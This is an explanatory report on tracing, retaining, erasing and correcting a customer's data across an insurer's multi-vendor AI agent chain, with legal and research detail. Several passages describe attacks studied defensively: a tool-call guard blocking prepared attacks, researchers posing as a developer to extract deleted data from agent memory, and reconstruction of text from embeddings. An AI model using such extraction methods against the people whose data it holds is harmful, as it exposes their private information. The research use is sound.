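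The second tool, Aegis, intercepts each tool call a model requests before it runs. It allows the call, blocks it, or holds it for a person to review, and writes a signed record of the decision. In a test of 1,000 consecutive calls, it added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, and at most 23.1 milliseconds for 99 percent of calls. These delays are small compared with the one to thirty seconds a language model typically needs to respond. Aegis blocked all 48 prepared attacks and wrongly flagged 1.2 percent of 500 harmless calls. If a claim involved ten calls with independent errors, about 11 percent of harmless claims would trigger at least one false alarm. An insurer worried about delays would want to keep the records but block fewer calls.

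The third tool is for when the logs are gone. It hides a statistical signal in an AI model's choice of words, so that an auditor with the right key can later work out which of several agents wrote which part of a text. In tests with four to six agents, it correctly attributed between 82 and 87 percent of the text's tokens (words or parts of words). When the researchers removed all agent identifiers, agent-level attribution fell to between 21.5 and 24.5 percent, against 0 to 4.2 percent for the methods they compared it with. The tool would help the insurer little, because everyone already knows which model wrote the summary, and no signal in the wording can recover the pages that the retrieval vendor returned.

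The results make it quite plausible that a single company can keep protected logs with little overhead, but they are much weaker evidence that six companies can. Nian and colleagues examined no commercial systems and never ran a complete audit. They list as an open problem how several parties could reach a joint verdict when each has only part of the trace.

### Linking the logs of six companies

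When the customer's message arrives, the platform creates a random trace identifier for the task and attaches it to every request it sends. Each recipient writes the identifier in its own log and passes it on if it calls another company. The common format comes from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), and a value looks like this:

`00-7c1e5b0f9a3d4e62b8d1f04c6a927e35-5f2b9c81d7e604aa-01`

The long middle part identifies the whole task. The shorter part after it identifies the operation that made the request, so the recipient can record its own work as a child of that operation. The final digits indicate whether the sender is recording this trace. Many systems record only a sample of traces to save money, but an agent that decides whose claim has to wait should record every trace.

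Model Context Protocol (MCP) documentation now specifies the keys `traceparent`, `tracestate` and `baggage` for these values in a request's `_meta` field. Some software kits already used these names, but without an agreed spelling, one company's variant would have broken the link to the next company's logs. According to the MCP maintainers, a trace can now start in the host application, follow a tool call through the server to whatever the server calls next, and appear as a single tree.

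The single tree depends on every company passing the identifier along and sending its entries to the same place. The documentation for Langfuse, a monitoring product, explains that an MCP client and server produce separate traces by default, which can suit systems that different teams manage. The booking firm is unlikely to send its internal logs to the platform unasked, but it can more easily agree to store the identifier and use it to find entries when the insurer has a question.

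Parent and child links establish the order of operations within a task even if the companies' clocks disagree. Ordering events outside the task depends on timestamps. If the retrieval vendor rebuilt its index at 10:02 and the agent searched at 10:03, a clock two minutes off could make the search appear to come first, and investigators could wrongly clear the vendor. Each company should therefore synchronize its clocks to a common reference, log times in UTC, and record both when an event occurred and when the log received it.

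The `baggage` key can carry further details. Kube Agentic Networking's *0033 Observability*, a proposal from a group working on the Kubernetes server software, would use it to identify the agent and the user who delegated the task, obfuscating the user's identifier if necessary. These identifiers help with attribution but can spread personal data. If the platform put the customer number in the baggage, the retrieval vendor would receive it with every search of the claims manual, and that logging setting could make the vendor a sub-processor. A random trace identifier that only the platform can match to a customer is safer.

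### What the standards leave out

An identifier connects log entries but doesn't determine their contents. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project for collecting technical logs and measurements, sets common names for what agent software should log in its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*. An entry for an agent's run must name the operation and the model's provider, and should include the requested model, the agent's version, the conversation and the data source where these are available. The conventions also recommend recording the model that responded, which can be a more specific version than the one requested.

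OpenTelemetry makes it optional to record the instructions, the messages to the model and its replies, and warns that they may contain sensitive information. It also advises against recording tool definitions by default because they can be large. A platform that keeps the default settings therefore records the agent's steps without the text that explains them. The data source field identifies the collection the agent searched but not the passages it retrieved. The conventions still have "development" status, so field names may change.

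MCP, meanwhile, is phasing out its own logging channel, which the July revision deprecated. The channel lets a tool server send log messages to the client, so the platform receives a copy of whatever the booking firm has its server report. The MCP proposal behind the change argues that ordinary logging tools do the job better and that the feature burdens everyone who implements the protocol. It recommends the standard error stream for servers running on the same machine, and OpenTelemetry for structured logs. The messages still work, but developers who use the official Python kit get a visible warning, according to MCP's *Deprecated features*. The MCP registry lists the first revision released on or after 28 July 2027 as the earliest that could remove the feature.

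The switch affects who holds the evidence. If a server runs on the platform's own machine, the platform can still capture its error stream. A remote operator such as the booking firm decides where its OpenTelemetry data go, and will usually choose its own system. The platform then loses its separate copy of the messages unless a contract provides for one. The loss is modest, since the operator always controlled what the server reported and the platform still receives every tool result. But an insurer that relied on these messages will need a replacement, and has at least until next summer to arrange it.

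### Exposing later edits

A company can protect a log with a *hash*, a short fingerprint that a program computes from a text. Changing "refused" to "withdrawn" in the text produces a completely different fingerprint. In a hash chain, each entry includes the fingerprint of the one before it, so editing an old entry breaks every later link. Hash chains are level 2 on the scale Nian and colleagues use.

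A chain doesn't stop the owner of the log from rewriting an entry and recomputing everything after it. To detect that, somebody else has to hold a fingerprint from before the edit. The memory vendor could send the insurer the last fingerprint of each day, a few dozen characters that reveal nothing about any customer. If the vendor later produced a log that didn't match, the insurer would know that somebody had altered it, though not necessarily what had changed. A signature adds proof of who issued the record, but a vendor that holds its own signing key can sign a rewritten version too.

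The insurer should have the text itself for the most important entries. The platform can send a copy to storage that the insurer controls as soon as each task ends, before a complaint gives anyone a motive to edit it. The copy also survives if the platform goes bankrupt or closes the account.

None of this makes a record true. The false summary would have passed every check, and hashes can't reveal an event that nobody logged.

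### A complaint on day 20

Suppose the six companies keep their logs for the periods below, counted from the day the agent put the claim in the queue. The platform and the model company use the default settings and record each step but not its text.

| Log | Kept for | What it shows | On day 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurer | 365 days | When the claim entered and left the queue, and who reviewed it | Available |
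| Platform | 30 days | The order of steps, the instructions in force, and that a search took place | 10 days left |
| Model company | 30 days | The exact model version and the time of each request | 10 days left |
| Memory vendor | 90 days | The text of the summary it returned | Available |
| Retrieval vendor | 7 days | The passages it returned | Gone |
| Booking firm's tool server | 90 days | That no call arrived for this customer | Available |

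An investigator could reconstruct the whole decision for seven days, until the retrieval vendor's log expired, four days before the claim left the queue. When the customer complains on day 20, the summary still provides an obvious explanation. But suppose the retrieval vendor had also rebuilt its index that month and restored the outdated page about top-floor flats, which would have sent her claim to review too. The summary points to the platform and the insurer's own rule, while the page points to the retrieval vendor. Rerunning the model can't show which one sent the claim to review, because nobody knows which passages to include.

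The insurer has ten days to get the platform and the model company to preserve their records. After day 30, the evidence of the model version and the order of the steps is gone. After day 90, the log of the summary as the agent received it and the booking firm's evidence that no call arrived are also gone. For the rest of the year, the insurer can show only that a claim waited eleven days.

It wouldn't help for the insurer to keep its logs longer, because full reconstruction is possible only until the first of the logs it depends on is deleted. The retrieval vendor could keep its log longer, but it would take less storage for the platform to record the name, edition and page number of every passage it receives, along with a hash of the text. The insurer wrote the manual and can keep every edition, so it can find the page again and use the hash to confirm the wording. If these details are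 filed under the trace identifier alone, an outsider can learn nothing about the customer from them, but they remain personal data for the platform, which can match the identifier to her.

The conversation that produced the summary took place two years earlier, so even the insurer's 365-day log doesn't cover it. Keeping every log for as long as the memory entries last would be expensive and hard to justify. Each memory entry should instead carry its own provenance for as long as it exists: the date, the claim number, and the customer's sentence that the model based it on. If this entry had included "I'd like to withdraw the claim", a reviewer could have seen the error without any log.

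### Log duties under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act will require some of this record-keeping for high-risk systems from 2 December 2027 at the earliest. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and substantial modifications, and help the provider and deployer monitor the system. The article lists minimum fields for remote biometric identification but leaves the contents open for other systems. A log that lists an agent's steps but omits their text might therefore comply even if nobody could use it to explain a decision.

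Providers must keep these logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. Article 26(6) sets the same minimum for deployers, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*. Other EU or national law, especially data protection law, can change the period. Financial institutions subject to EU rules on internal governance keep the logs with the documents those rules already require.

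Both duties cover logs only "to the extent such logs are under their control". For this reason, datenschutz notizen describes retention as a shared obligation, with each company responsible for the logs it controls. The burst-pipe agent is probably not high-risk, but if the insurer used the same six companies to price health policies, the platform, as provider, would have to keep its logs for at least six months instead of 30 days. The insurer already keeps its logs for 365 days, which would be enough. The retrieval vendor is neither provider nor deployer, so it would have no duty of its own under these articles and could keep deleting its log after seven days.

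The platform arguably controls that log, since it hired the vendor and could set a retention period in the contract. The vendor might answer that the platform can't open the vendor's systems and gets only what the vendor agrees to export. Neither article defines control, so a provider that wants to be safe should write the six-month retention period into its supplier contracts or have suppliers send it their logs as they are made.

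### Logs as a second store of personal data

A complete trace of the customer's claim contains her address, anything she said about her finances, and her complaint about the neighbor's bath. Keeping such traces for a year in case something goes wrong means keeping the same kinds of details about thousands of people whose claims caused no problems. AEPD names excessive retention among the threats that agents pose, and its proposed measures include strict retention periods and a policy of selectively not logging. Extra copies also make deletion requests harder to carry out, because each copy has to be found.

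Yet the AEPD's measures also include traceability and ways to repeat what an agent did, so the agency isn't asking organizations to go without records. Organizations still have to decide which parts to keep and for how long. Nian and colleagues suggest selective recording, redaction, encryption and hashed summaries, but acknowledge that they haven't established which of these leave enough detail for an audit.

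OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* recommend storing sensitive or very large text outside the trace and recording only a reference to it, which allows separate access controls. An engineer looking into a slow response can then read the list of steps without seeing what the customer wrote. The conventions don't yet define a common format for the references, so each company in the chain may write them differently.

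Separating the two parts lets the insurer keep them for different lengths of time. It could keep the list of steps, with its identifiers, versions and hashes, for 365 days. It could delete the text after 30 days if the claim went through normally, but keep it until the deadline for complaints has passed if the agent delayed the claim, reduced it or sent it to review. Anyone can guess a short text such as "previous claim refused", hash it and look for a match. Mixing in a secret random value before hashing prevents this.

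Selective retention will sometimes discard text that is needed later. If the agent wrongly told a customer that her policy didn't cover a leak and she never filed a claim, nothing in the insurer's systems would mark that conversation as harmful, and its text would expire after 30 days. The insurer could keep a small random sample of ordinary conversations for longer and have someone read them. This may reveal that the agent gives such advice, but it probably won't preserve the evidence for that customer.

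## Deleting a person's data from every store

Every log the insurer keeps for an investigation is also a copy it has to find when somebody asks for deletion. Suppose the customer learns about the false summary and asks the insurer to delete everything its agent has stored about her. By then a claims handler has taken her claim out of the queue and booked a plumber by phone, so the booking firm has a visit record too. Her request concerns all six organizations, plus the cloud company whose machines the memory vendor rents.

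### What the customer can have erased

Article 17 of the GDPR entitles a person to have a controller erase her data without undue delay if one of six grounds applies. Two of these grounds are that the data are no longer necessary for their purpose and that the controller processed them unlawfully. The false summary fits both reasonably well, because it never helped anyone handle a claim and the GDPR requires controllers to take reasonable steps to erase or correct inaccurate data. She could ask for a correction instead, but a corrected summary would only repeat what the claims system already records.

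The insurer can keep much of her claims file. Two of Article 17's five exceptions matter to an insurer: a duty under EU or national law to keep records, and the need to bring or defend legal claims. Her complaint about the eleven-day wait could end in court, where both sides might want the summary as evidence. The insurer can *restrict* one copy under Article 18, which means storing it and doing almost nothing else with it. It would move the summary to a complaint file that the agent can't search, note the dates the agent fetched it, and have the other copies deleted without waiting for the complaint to end.

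Many controllers are less careful with the exceptions. EDPB's *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026) reports on a joint action in which 32 authorities questioned organizations about erasure during 2025, and 764 organizations replied. More than a dozen authorities reported problems with refusals. Some controllers applied an exception without looking at the individual request, and some couldn't say how many requests they had refused. The authorities that took enforcement action nevertheless found the refusals justified overall.

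The report also describes a Maltese vehicle insurer that kept the data of someone who had asked for a quote but never bought a policy. The regulator found no law requiring the insurer to keep the data and ordered it to erase them. The home insurer has a better argument for keeping its claims file, because its customer has a policy and the withdrawn claim is part of that policy's history, but this argument doesn't extend to the agent's summary.

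As with an access request, the insurer has one month to tell her what it has done or that it is extending the deadline. If it refuses any part of her request, it must give its reasons and tell her that she can complain to the regulator or go to court.

### Finding the records and passing on the instruction

The board recommends mapping personal data and where it is stored before any request arrives. Some organizations in the 2025 action couldn't locate everything a request covered, and one assumed emails were out of scope. Others treated closing a person's online account as erasure, but kept the data in their internal systems. The insurer could make the same mistake with the platform's "reset memory" button if it hides the summaries but leaves the transcripts in place.

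A search by customer number finds the summary but may miss other records. If the neighbor whose bath overflowed is insured with the same company, the notes on his claim could name her. The retrieval vendor may have filed her messages under trace identifiers. So the insurer should give the platform her name, address, customer number and claim numbers. The platform can look up the matching trace identifiers and handles, then send each supplier only the identifiers that supplier already uses, so that the deletion request doesn't reveal her name to suppliers that never had it.

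| Holder | What it may hold | Who tells it to delete | What a simple deletion can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurer | Claims file, exported transcripts | Its own staff | Copies attached to emails |
| Platform | Conversations, step logs | Insurer | Logs set aside for her complaint |
| Model company | The text of each step | Platform | Caches, and logs that a court has ordered it to keep |
| Memory vendor | The summary and its embedding | Platform | Cached search results |
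| Retrieval vendor | Queries that contain her message | Platform | Queries without a customer number |
| Cloud company | Backups of the memory store | Memory vendor | Older backups that have yet to expire |
| Booking firm | Her address, photographs and visit record | Nobody; the insurer informs it and it decides | Photographs forwarded to the plumber |

The GDPR requires the platform's processor contract to cover help with individual deletion requests. The contract's deletion clause, under Article 28(3)(g), applies only when the service ends. The controller then chooses whether the platform deletes or returns the data, and the platform must delete existing copies unless EU or national law requires it to keep them. If the contract mentions deletion only at the end of the service, it doesn't settle how quickly the platform must remove one person's summary while the service continues.

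California puts the relay into the statute. Under the California Consumer Privacy Act, a business that accepts a deletion request has to notify its service providers and contractors. They must delete the data at the business's direction and notify their own service providers in turn. The business must also notify anyone to whom it sold or shared the data, unless that is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. The GDPR gets a similar result through the chain of contracts, so a European insurer depends on every link having been written properly. (A Californian insurer might not owe the customer all of this, because separate financial and insurance privacy laws cover much of the data about policyholders.)

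California's deletion right has covered only data that a business collected from the person. According to CalPrivacy's *California Expands Privacy Protections by Strengthening Deletion Rights* (2026), a law signed on 27 September will extend it on 1 January 2027 to data obtained from third parties. It has been unclear whether a model's summary of a conversation counts as data collected from the customer, and the wider right should make that question less important.

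If the platform, the memory vendor and the cloud company handle a deletion request one after another and take ten days each, the whole month passes before the insurer has checked anything. The platform should send the instruction to all its suppliers on the same day, and the memory vendor should forward it to the cloud company immediately.

### Recipients that make their own decision

The insurer can't instruct the booking firm, which is a separate controller. But Article 19 requires a controller that erases data to inform every recipient it disclosed the data to, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. The firm then applies Article 17 to its own records. It may have to keep the invoice for tax purposes, and perhaps the visit record while its guarantee on the repair lasts, but it would struggle to justify keeping photographs of her kitchen for years.

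The Court of Justice dealt with a longer chain in *Proximus* (C-129/21). Proximus, a Belgian telecoms company, published telephone directories using customer details from other operators. In 2019 a customer of one of those operators, Telenet, asked Proximus to leave him out, and Proximus did. Telenet then sent a routine update with his new details, which it had not marked as confidential, and Proximus's system automatically imported them and listed him again. Proximus had also passed his details to other directory publishers. The Belgian regulator fined Proximus 20,000 euros.

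The court held in October 2022 that a regulator may require a company in this position to inform other controllers, including the operator that supplied the data and the publishers that received them. If several controllers rely on the same consent, the person can withdraw it by contacting any one of them. A regulator can also order the company to take reasonable steps to inform search engines, because Article 17(2) covers data that a controller has made public.

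The ruling on consent doesn't apply directly to the insurer, which handles claims mainly because it has a contract with the customer, but the duty to inform recipients still applies because Article 19 covers erasure on any ground. The facts of the case also show how an automatic update could undo a deletion. If the platform deletes the summary on Monday and a nightly job summarizes old conversations again, the false refusal could be back on Tuesday. The platform has to delete the conversation first or exclude it from the job. California's new law lets businesses keep a *suppression list* for this reason, a small record of whose data they must not take in again.

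### One request for more than 650 companies

Data brokers sell information about people with whom they have no direct relationship. California residents can ask every registered broker to delete their data with a single request through the Delete Request and Opt-out Platform (DROP), which is run by the California Privacy Protection Agency (CalPrivacy). According to CalPrivacy's *Delete Request and Opt-Out Platform (DROP)*, brokers have had to collect these requests at least every 45 days since 1 August 2026, and a request also covers data held by a broker's service providers and contractors.

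CalPrivacy's *DROP FAQ* (2026) explains that the system hashes a person's phone number, email address and other identifiers as soon as she enters them. Each broker hashes its own records in the same way and looks for identical values, so it learns whose data to delete only if it finds a match. She can add her car's identification number or her phone's advertising identifier to make a match more likely. According to CalPrivacy's *DROP Data Broker Deletions, How Do They Work?* (2026), the broker then has 45 days to delete the data. A request can take up to 90 days in all.

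About 550,000 people had signed up by the beginning of October. For 99 percent of them, at least one broker had deleted data, and for 70 percent, at least 100 brokers had. Smalley (2026), in *California privacy agency director Kemp to leave after two-year tenure*, reported more than 600,000 users on 24 November, with an average of over 200 deletions each, or at least 120 million in total. Before the platform, people rarely asked brokers to delete their data. Bloomberg Government's *Most California Data Brokers Saw Few Privacy Opt-Out Requests* found that nearly 150 of some 570 registered brokers had received no deletion requests, according to their latest disclosures. Requests were also rare in the European action, where most of the organizations questioned had received no erasure request in two years.

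The deletion figures come from the brokers themselves. A broker reports one of five results for each request: deleted, exempt, opted out, record not found, or pending. "Deleted" doesn't cover exempt information, such as public records or details the person gave the broker directly. Tobin (2026) points out in *The Fine Print*, a column on the app company Sirveil's blog, that the agency's own October release described nearly 100 million profiles as "reported deleted". Independent audits of brokers don't begin until 2028. In June, The Markup's *Californians can protect their personal data with one click* (2026) invited readers to help test whether brokers comply.

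DROP doesn't cover the memory vendor, because the vendor doesn't sell data. Parts of its design would still suit the insurer's chain, especially the fixed deadline for every holder and the short list of standard answers. Its matching would work less well, because brokers match on fields such as phone numbers, which a stored sentence about "the lady in the top-floor flat" doesn't have. A memory vendor that searched only for hashed identifiers could truthfully report "record not found" while still holding the sentence.

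### Why erasing the original is not enough

An agent's memory contains many derived copies of a person's data. The platform summarizes a conversation, the memory vendor turns the summary into an embedding, and a cache may keep the result of a search. Ding and colleagues list "deletion propagation" among five properties that a memory system should preserve, and observe that nothing in today's agents prevents a deleted record from surviving in a derived copy.

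*Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents*, a study by Chen, Zhang and colleagues from the business software company Workday, measured how often this happens. The researchers took long chat histories from LongMemEval, a test of agents' memory, and hid invented codes such as `XQ7-VIOLET-3829` in the user's messages. The agent stored the histories as raw text, lists of key facts or one-sentence summaries. The researchers deleted the codes in various ways, then tried to recover them by asking for a code directly, asking the agent what it remembered about the user, and posing as a developer requesting a debugging dump.

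Their main experiment, on how much stored information an outsider can extract, used 500 histories. The deletion test used only 50. These are the shares of cases in which a code remained recoverable when the agent had stored key facts:

| What the researchers deleted | Gemma 3 12B | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 21% | 20% |
| The original text only | 21% | 22% |
| The original, with the derived copy rewritten, dropped or redacted | 0% | 0% |

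Deleting only the original had no measurable effect when the agent also kept a derived copy. Most codes were already gone because the model had left them out when it wrote down the key facts, and any code that had reached the derived copy stayed there. All three ways of treating that copy removed the codes: writing a new summary from the cleaned conversation, removing the passage, and replacing the code with a redaction marker. When the agent stored only raw text, deleting the original was enough, and the recoverable share fell to zero from 79 percent on Gemma and 70 percent on GPT-4o-mini.

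The 20 percent figure may be too low for an ordinary fact about a person, because summaries tend to drop random strings and keep the gist. In the same study, summarizing barely changed Gemma's recall of facts that can be paraphrased (from about 44 to 43 percent) but lowered its recall of exact strings from about 40 to 32 percent. "Previous claim refused" is a fact that can be paraphrased. The deletion test also looked only for exact codes, so it would have missed a fact that survived in other words. With only 50 histories, the 22 percent for GPT-4o-mini could plausibly be anything from 14 to 31 percent.

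Chen and colleagues didn't test whether embeddings or caches still contained the codes. Morris and colleagues showed in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2023) that a program can reconstruct a text from the numbers in its embedding. Their program guesses the text, then repeatedly revises the guess by comparing its embedding with the original one. For one widely used embedding model, it recovered 92 percent of short passages (32 tokens) word for word. It also recovered 89 percent of patients' full names from embeddings of clinical notes.

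The attacker needs the stored numbers and access to the model that produced them. Longer texts are harder to reconstruct, but a summary like the customer's is short enough. So the memory vendor has to delete the embedding along with the text, and check how its search index handles deletion. Many indexes only hide a deleted entry from searches and keep its numbers on disk until the next rebuild.

Some organizations remove identifying details instead of deleting a record. The EDPB accepts this if nobody can be identified afterwards, but several authorities found that some organizations had only replaced names with codes or masked part of the data. If the memory vendor replaced her customer number with a random one but kept a sentence about a top-floor flat, its street and the neighbor's bath, many people could still identify her.

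### Proof of deletion, and its limits

The board recommends that controllers verify an erasure and be able to demonstrate it. Some organizations use software that automatically records every deletion. A useful record from the memory vendor would identify the entry without repeating its contents, list each store the vendor checked, and give the date the last backup expires.

One experimental system builds such a record into the memory itself. *SuperLocalMemory 4.0* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) describes open software that an organization runs on its own machines. The software can store the same memory in several forms, such as entries in a database, a vector index and a graph of related facts. It registers a component as the owner of each derived form, or projection. When the organization erases a memory, every registered owner has to remove its version, and the system checks that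 the version is gone. The system then lists the results in a manifest protected by a hash. If an owner fails, the manifest marks the operation as degraded instead of complete.

Bhardwaj and colleagues ran eleven tests of the system's reliability mechanisms 200 times each. The mechanism behaved as intended in 2,199 of the 2,200 runs, and the exception involved writing a memory, not erasing one. They caution that no test covered the whole path from a user's request to the final record, and that the runs were too similar to estimate a general failure rate from.

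The guarantee covers three registered projection owners, but not unregistered copies, such as a transcript that an engineer exported to investigate a bug. In the insurer's case, the memory vendor could run this software perfectly and issue a correct manifest while the platform's conversation history and the model company's logs still contained the summary. To prevent this, each company would have to register its stores with somebody who could see the whole list. The insurer is the obvious candidate, because the EDPB already expects it to know every processor in the chain.

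Bhardwaj and colleagues also found ten mechanisms in their own system that had no effect, even though they had built them correctly and connected them. One was supposed to adjust how fast memories fade according to how much the system trusted them. The program called it for every fact, but it looked for a column in the wrong table, so it did nothing and raised no error. They conclude that a mechanism's own signals can't reveal that it has stopped working. A deletion receipt from the program that did the deleting has the same weakness, and so do the brokers' reports to DROP.

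The insurer therefore needs a check that doesn't rely on the receipt. It can open a test claim under her customer number and confirm that the context the platform assembles contains no summary. It can also search an export of the store for her name. Neither check covers logs or caches that never feed the agent, but they cover the copies most likely to delay her next claim.

### Letting backups expire

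Deleting one person's entry from a backup can damage the backup, which the company may need after a ransomware attack. Half of the authorities in the European action had concerns about how organizations handle deletion from backups. Many organizations had no procedure and waited for a newer backup to overwrite the old one. The EDPB expects organizations to keep track of erasure requests and apply them again to any system they restore, but it doesn't insist on editing backups in every case. It hasn't yet explained what "without undue delay" means for a backup. California's regulations are clearer and let a business delay deleting archived data until it restores the data or next uses it commercially.

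Suppose the memory vendor keeps daily backups for 35 days and deletes the summary on day 8. The last backup containing it expires around day 43, after the insurer's one-month deadline, so the insurer should tell the customer that backup copies will remain until then. If the vendor's database fails on day 20 and the vendor restores the backup from day 5, the summary returns. The vendor has to reapply its list of deletions to the restored database before the platform reconnects.

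RAND's *Memory Management, Delete When Able, Encrypt or Purge Stored Prompts and Results* recommends disabling, encrypting or purging an agent's stored memory once nobody needs it. If the vendor encrypts each customer's entries with a separate key, destroying one customer's key makes every encrypted copy of her entries unreadable at once, including those in old backups. This only works if the vendor has kept the key out of those backups. Destroying the key also doesn't affect embeddings if the vendor leaves them unencrypted for searching, as it probably will.

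### The odds that every holder succeeds

Even reliable companies can produce an unreliable chain. If each of six holders deletes completely with probability 0.95, and their failures are independent, the probability that all of them succeed is

0.95⁶ ≈ 0.735

or about 74 percent. Out of 1,000 requests, roughly 265 would leave something behind. Adding the cloud company as a seventh holder reduces the figure to about 70 percent. To reach 95 percent for all six together, each would have to succeed 99.1 percent of the time.

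The 0.95 is invented for illustration, and nobody has measured such a rate for companies like these. The failures are probably not independent either. If the platform sends every supplier the wrong customer number, for example, they all fail together. If each holder still succeeds 95 percent of the time, the chance that all of them delete the data ranges from 70 percent, if no two ever fail on the same request, to 95 percent, if they always fail together. When failures coincide, complete deletion is more common, but each failed request leaves more copies behind.

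Derived copies and backups make complete deletion less likely. If each of the six holders has an original, a derived copy and a backup, and a 95 percent chance of deleting each one, the chance that all 18 are deleted is about 40 percent. Checking helps a lot. With only one copy per holder, if the insurer's tests caught four out of five failures and the holders then fixed them, each holder's success rate would rise from 95 to 99 percent, and the chance that all six succeed would rise to about 94 percent.

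### When a court orders the data kept

A court may also forbid a company to delete data. The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI for using their articles to train its models. They argued that ChatGPT's output logs could contain evidence, and that users who had used ChatGPT to get around a paywall might delete their chats. On 13 May 2025 Ona Wang, a magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI to preserve the output logs it would otherwise delete. The order covered chats that users had deleted, which OpenAI normally removes within 30 days, and data that privacy laws would have required it to erase. OpenAI objected, but a district judge upheld the order in June.

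The order affected users of ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans, as well as most companies that used OpenAI's models through its API. It did not affect ChatGPT Enterprise or Edu. API customers with a *zero data retention* agreement were also unaffected, because OpenAI doesn't store their inputs and outputs.

In October 2025 the court approved an agreement between the parties that ended the general duty as of 26 September, about four and a half months after it began. OpenAI returned to its normal deletion schedule for new chats. It still had to keep what it had already saved under the order, along with data from accounts that the publishers flagged.

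A similar order against the insurer's model company would put European and American law in conflict. The exceptions for legal duties in Article 17 and for processors in Article 28(3)(g) cover only requirements under EU or member state law, so a New York court's order wouldn't qualify. The exception for legal claims might help, since the model company would be defending a lawsuit, but it isn't clear that a copyright dispute between other parties can justify keeping a policyholder's remarks about her ceiling.

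The insurer can prepare for preservation orders in its contracts. The platform could use the model company's service under zero data retention, and every supplier could promise to report an order within a few days, if the law allows. Zero retention may remove the only independent evidence of which model version answered, the model company's log, so the platform would have to record the version itself. If an order arrives, the insurer should tell the customer which copy remains, who has it and why, instead of confirming that all her data has been deleted.

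### Data already used in training

Deleting a summary from a store doesn't remove its influence on a model already trained on it. If the memory vendor has trained its search-ranking model on customers' summaries, it can leave hers out of the next model's training data. But the existing model's weights have no entry under her name that anyone could delete.

The only certain remedy is to retrain the model without her data, which is extremely expensive for a large language model. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule et al., 2021) proposes a cheaper method. The developer divides the training data into parts, trains a model on each and combines their answers. To delete a record, the developer then retrains only the model trained on that record. The developer has to plan for this from the start, and splitting the data can make the result less accurate. The method could suit a small ranking model. Other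 methods adjust the finished weights to suppress what the model learned, but it is difficult to prove that the information is gone.

How much this matters depends on whether the model can reproduce the data. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini et al., 2023) shows that models repeat a text more readily the more often it occurred in training. A model is therefore unlikely to reproduce a summary that appeared only once among billions of documents. The risk is greater for the false summary, because the model company's logs may hold many copies of it.

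In an opinion of December 2024, the EDPB said that models trained on personal data are not automatically anonymous. Regulators have to examine each case, and if a model was trained unlawfully, they can order the developer to erase part of the training data or the whole model. The US Federal Trade Commission obtained a similar remedy in 2021, when the photo app company Everalbum settled charges that it had kept the photographs of users who deactivated their accounts, despite promising to delete them. Everalbum had to delete those photographs, the face embeddings it had made without users' express consent, and the face recognition models it had developed with users' pictures.

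## Correcting wrong or tampered information

A company can delete an entry without knowing whether it is true, but to correct one, someone has to establish what happened, replace the entry and everything the agent made from it, and review the decisions that relied on it. Suppose the insurer's customer prefers correction to deletion, and wants the insurer to record that she withdrew her earlier claim and to undo what followed from the mistake.

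By now the mistake has spread to two other records. The platform also summarized the conversation in which she filed her new claim, and that summary describes her as "a customer with an earlier refusal". A nightly job then combined both summaries into a profile entry, "claims history needs checking". A search for "previous claim refused" would find only the original summary.

### The duty to keep data accurate

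Article 5(1)(d) of the GDPR requires personal data to be accurate and, where necessary, up to date. A controller must take every reasonable step to erase or rectify inaccurate data without delay, whether or not anyone complains. Article 16 gives the customer the right to have the insurer rectify inaccurate data about her and complete incomplete data, if need be by adding a statement of her own. Article 19 requires the insurer to pass the correction on to recipients of the data, with the same exceptions as for erasure.

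Accuracy depends on what the data are for. In *Nowak* (2017), the Court of Justice held that a candidate's exam answers are his personal data, but that he can't use the right to rectification to correct wrong answers, because they accurately show what he knew on the day. By the same reasoning, a transcript in which the customer gives the wrong date for a leak is still an accurate transcript. But the error in the summary does make it inaccurate, because the agent uses the summary as a record of how her claim ended.

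### How entries get into memory

Nobody at the insurer asked the agent to remember the old claim. That appears to be normal, at least for consumer products. Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, examined 2,050 memory entries that ChatGPT had saved. They recruited 80 regular users, mostly from Europe and the United States, who donated ChatGPT histories they had obtained through their GDPR right of access. Sixty-five of them had memory entries. The researchers searched the user's message just before each entry for words such as "remember", "store" and "forget", and found a request to save or forget something in only 84 messages, or 4 percent. ChatGPT had created the other 96 percent of entries without such a request.

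A keyword search will miss some unusually worded requests, but a larger study got almost the same result. In *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, Zaman and Hoque (2026) examined 7,051 entries from 766 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Using a multilingual word list that tolerated misspellings, they classed 95.4 percent of the entries as automatic. They also found cases where ChatGPT had stored passing symptoms as lasting conditions. Both studies cover ChatGPT's older memory design. OpenAI has since introduced a background process, "dreaming", which builds memory from many conversations at once. That could make it harder to trace an entry to a single message.

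Most entries matched what people had said. Dash and colleagues had another model, GPT-4o, rate how well each user's history supported each entry. It rated 77 percent as stated or paraphrased, 14 percent as logical inferences, 5 percent as weakly supported and 4 percent as unsupported. One person who asked for "bands like Nirvana" got the entry "User likes Nirvana." Some of the low ratings were probably unfair, because GPT-4o didn't have access to files users had uploaded. The ratings also don't show whether the users' statements were true.

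The study also suggests how an error can spread. On average, 70 percent of an entry's words appeared in the current conversation or the memories from it. Including memories from past conversations raised the figure to 84 percent, so old entries may be shaping new ones. The customer's second summary repeats her first in the same way.

### Correcting the insurer's records

A claims handler starts with the trace of this year's claim, which shows that the agent fetched the false summary. The platform then looks for entries made from that summary. The handler checks the summary against the claims system, which records a withdrawal, as the customer says.

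How to correct the source is less obvious, because the summary's source is the old conversation and nothing in it is wrong. The customer said she wanted to withdraw, and the model made the mistake when it condensed her words. If the platform still has the transcript, rewriting it would falsify evidence. The platform should attach the claim's official status to the transcript and change the instruction for writing summaries so that the model includes the claim number but not the outcome. The agent can then look up the outcome when it needs it.

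The platform next takes all three entries out of use before writing any replacements. If it rewrote them one at a time, the nightly job could combine a corrected entry with a false one.

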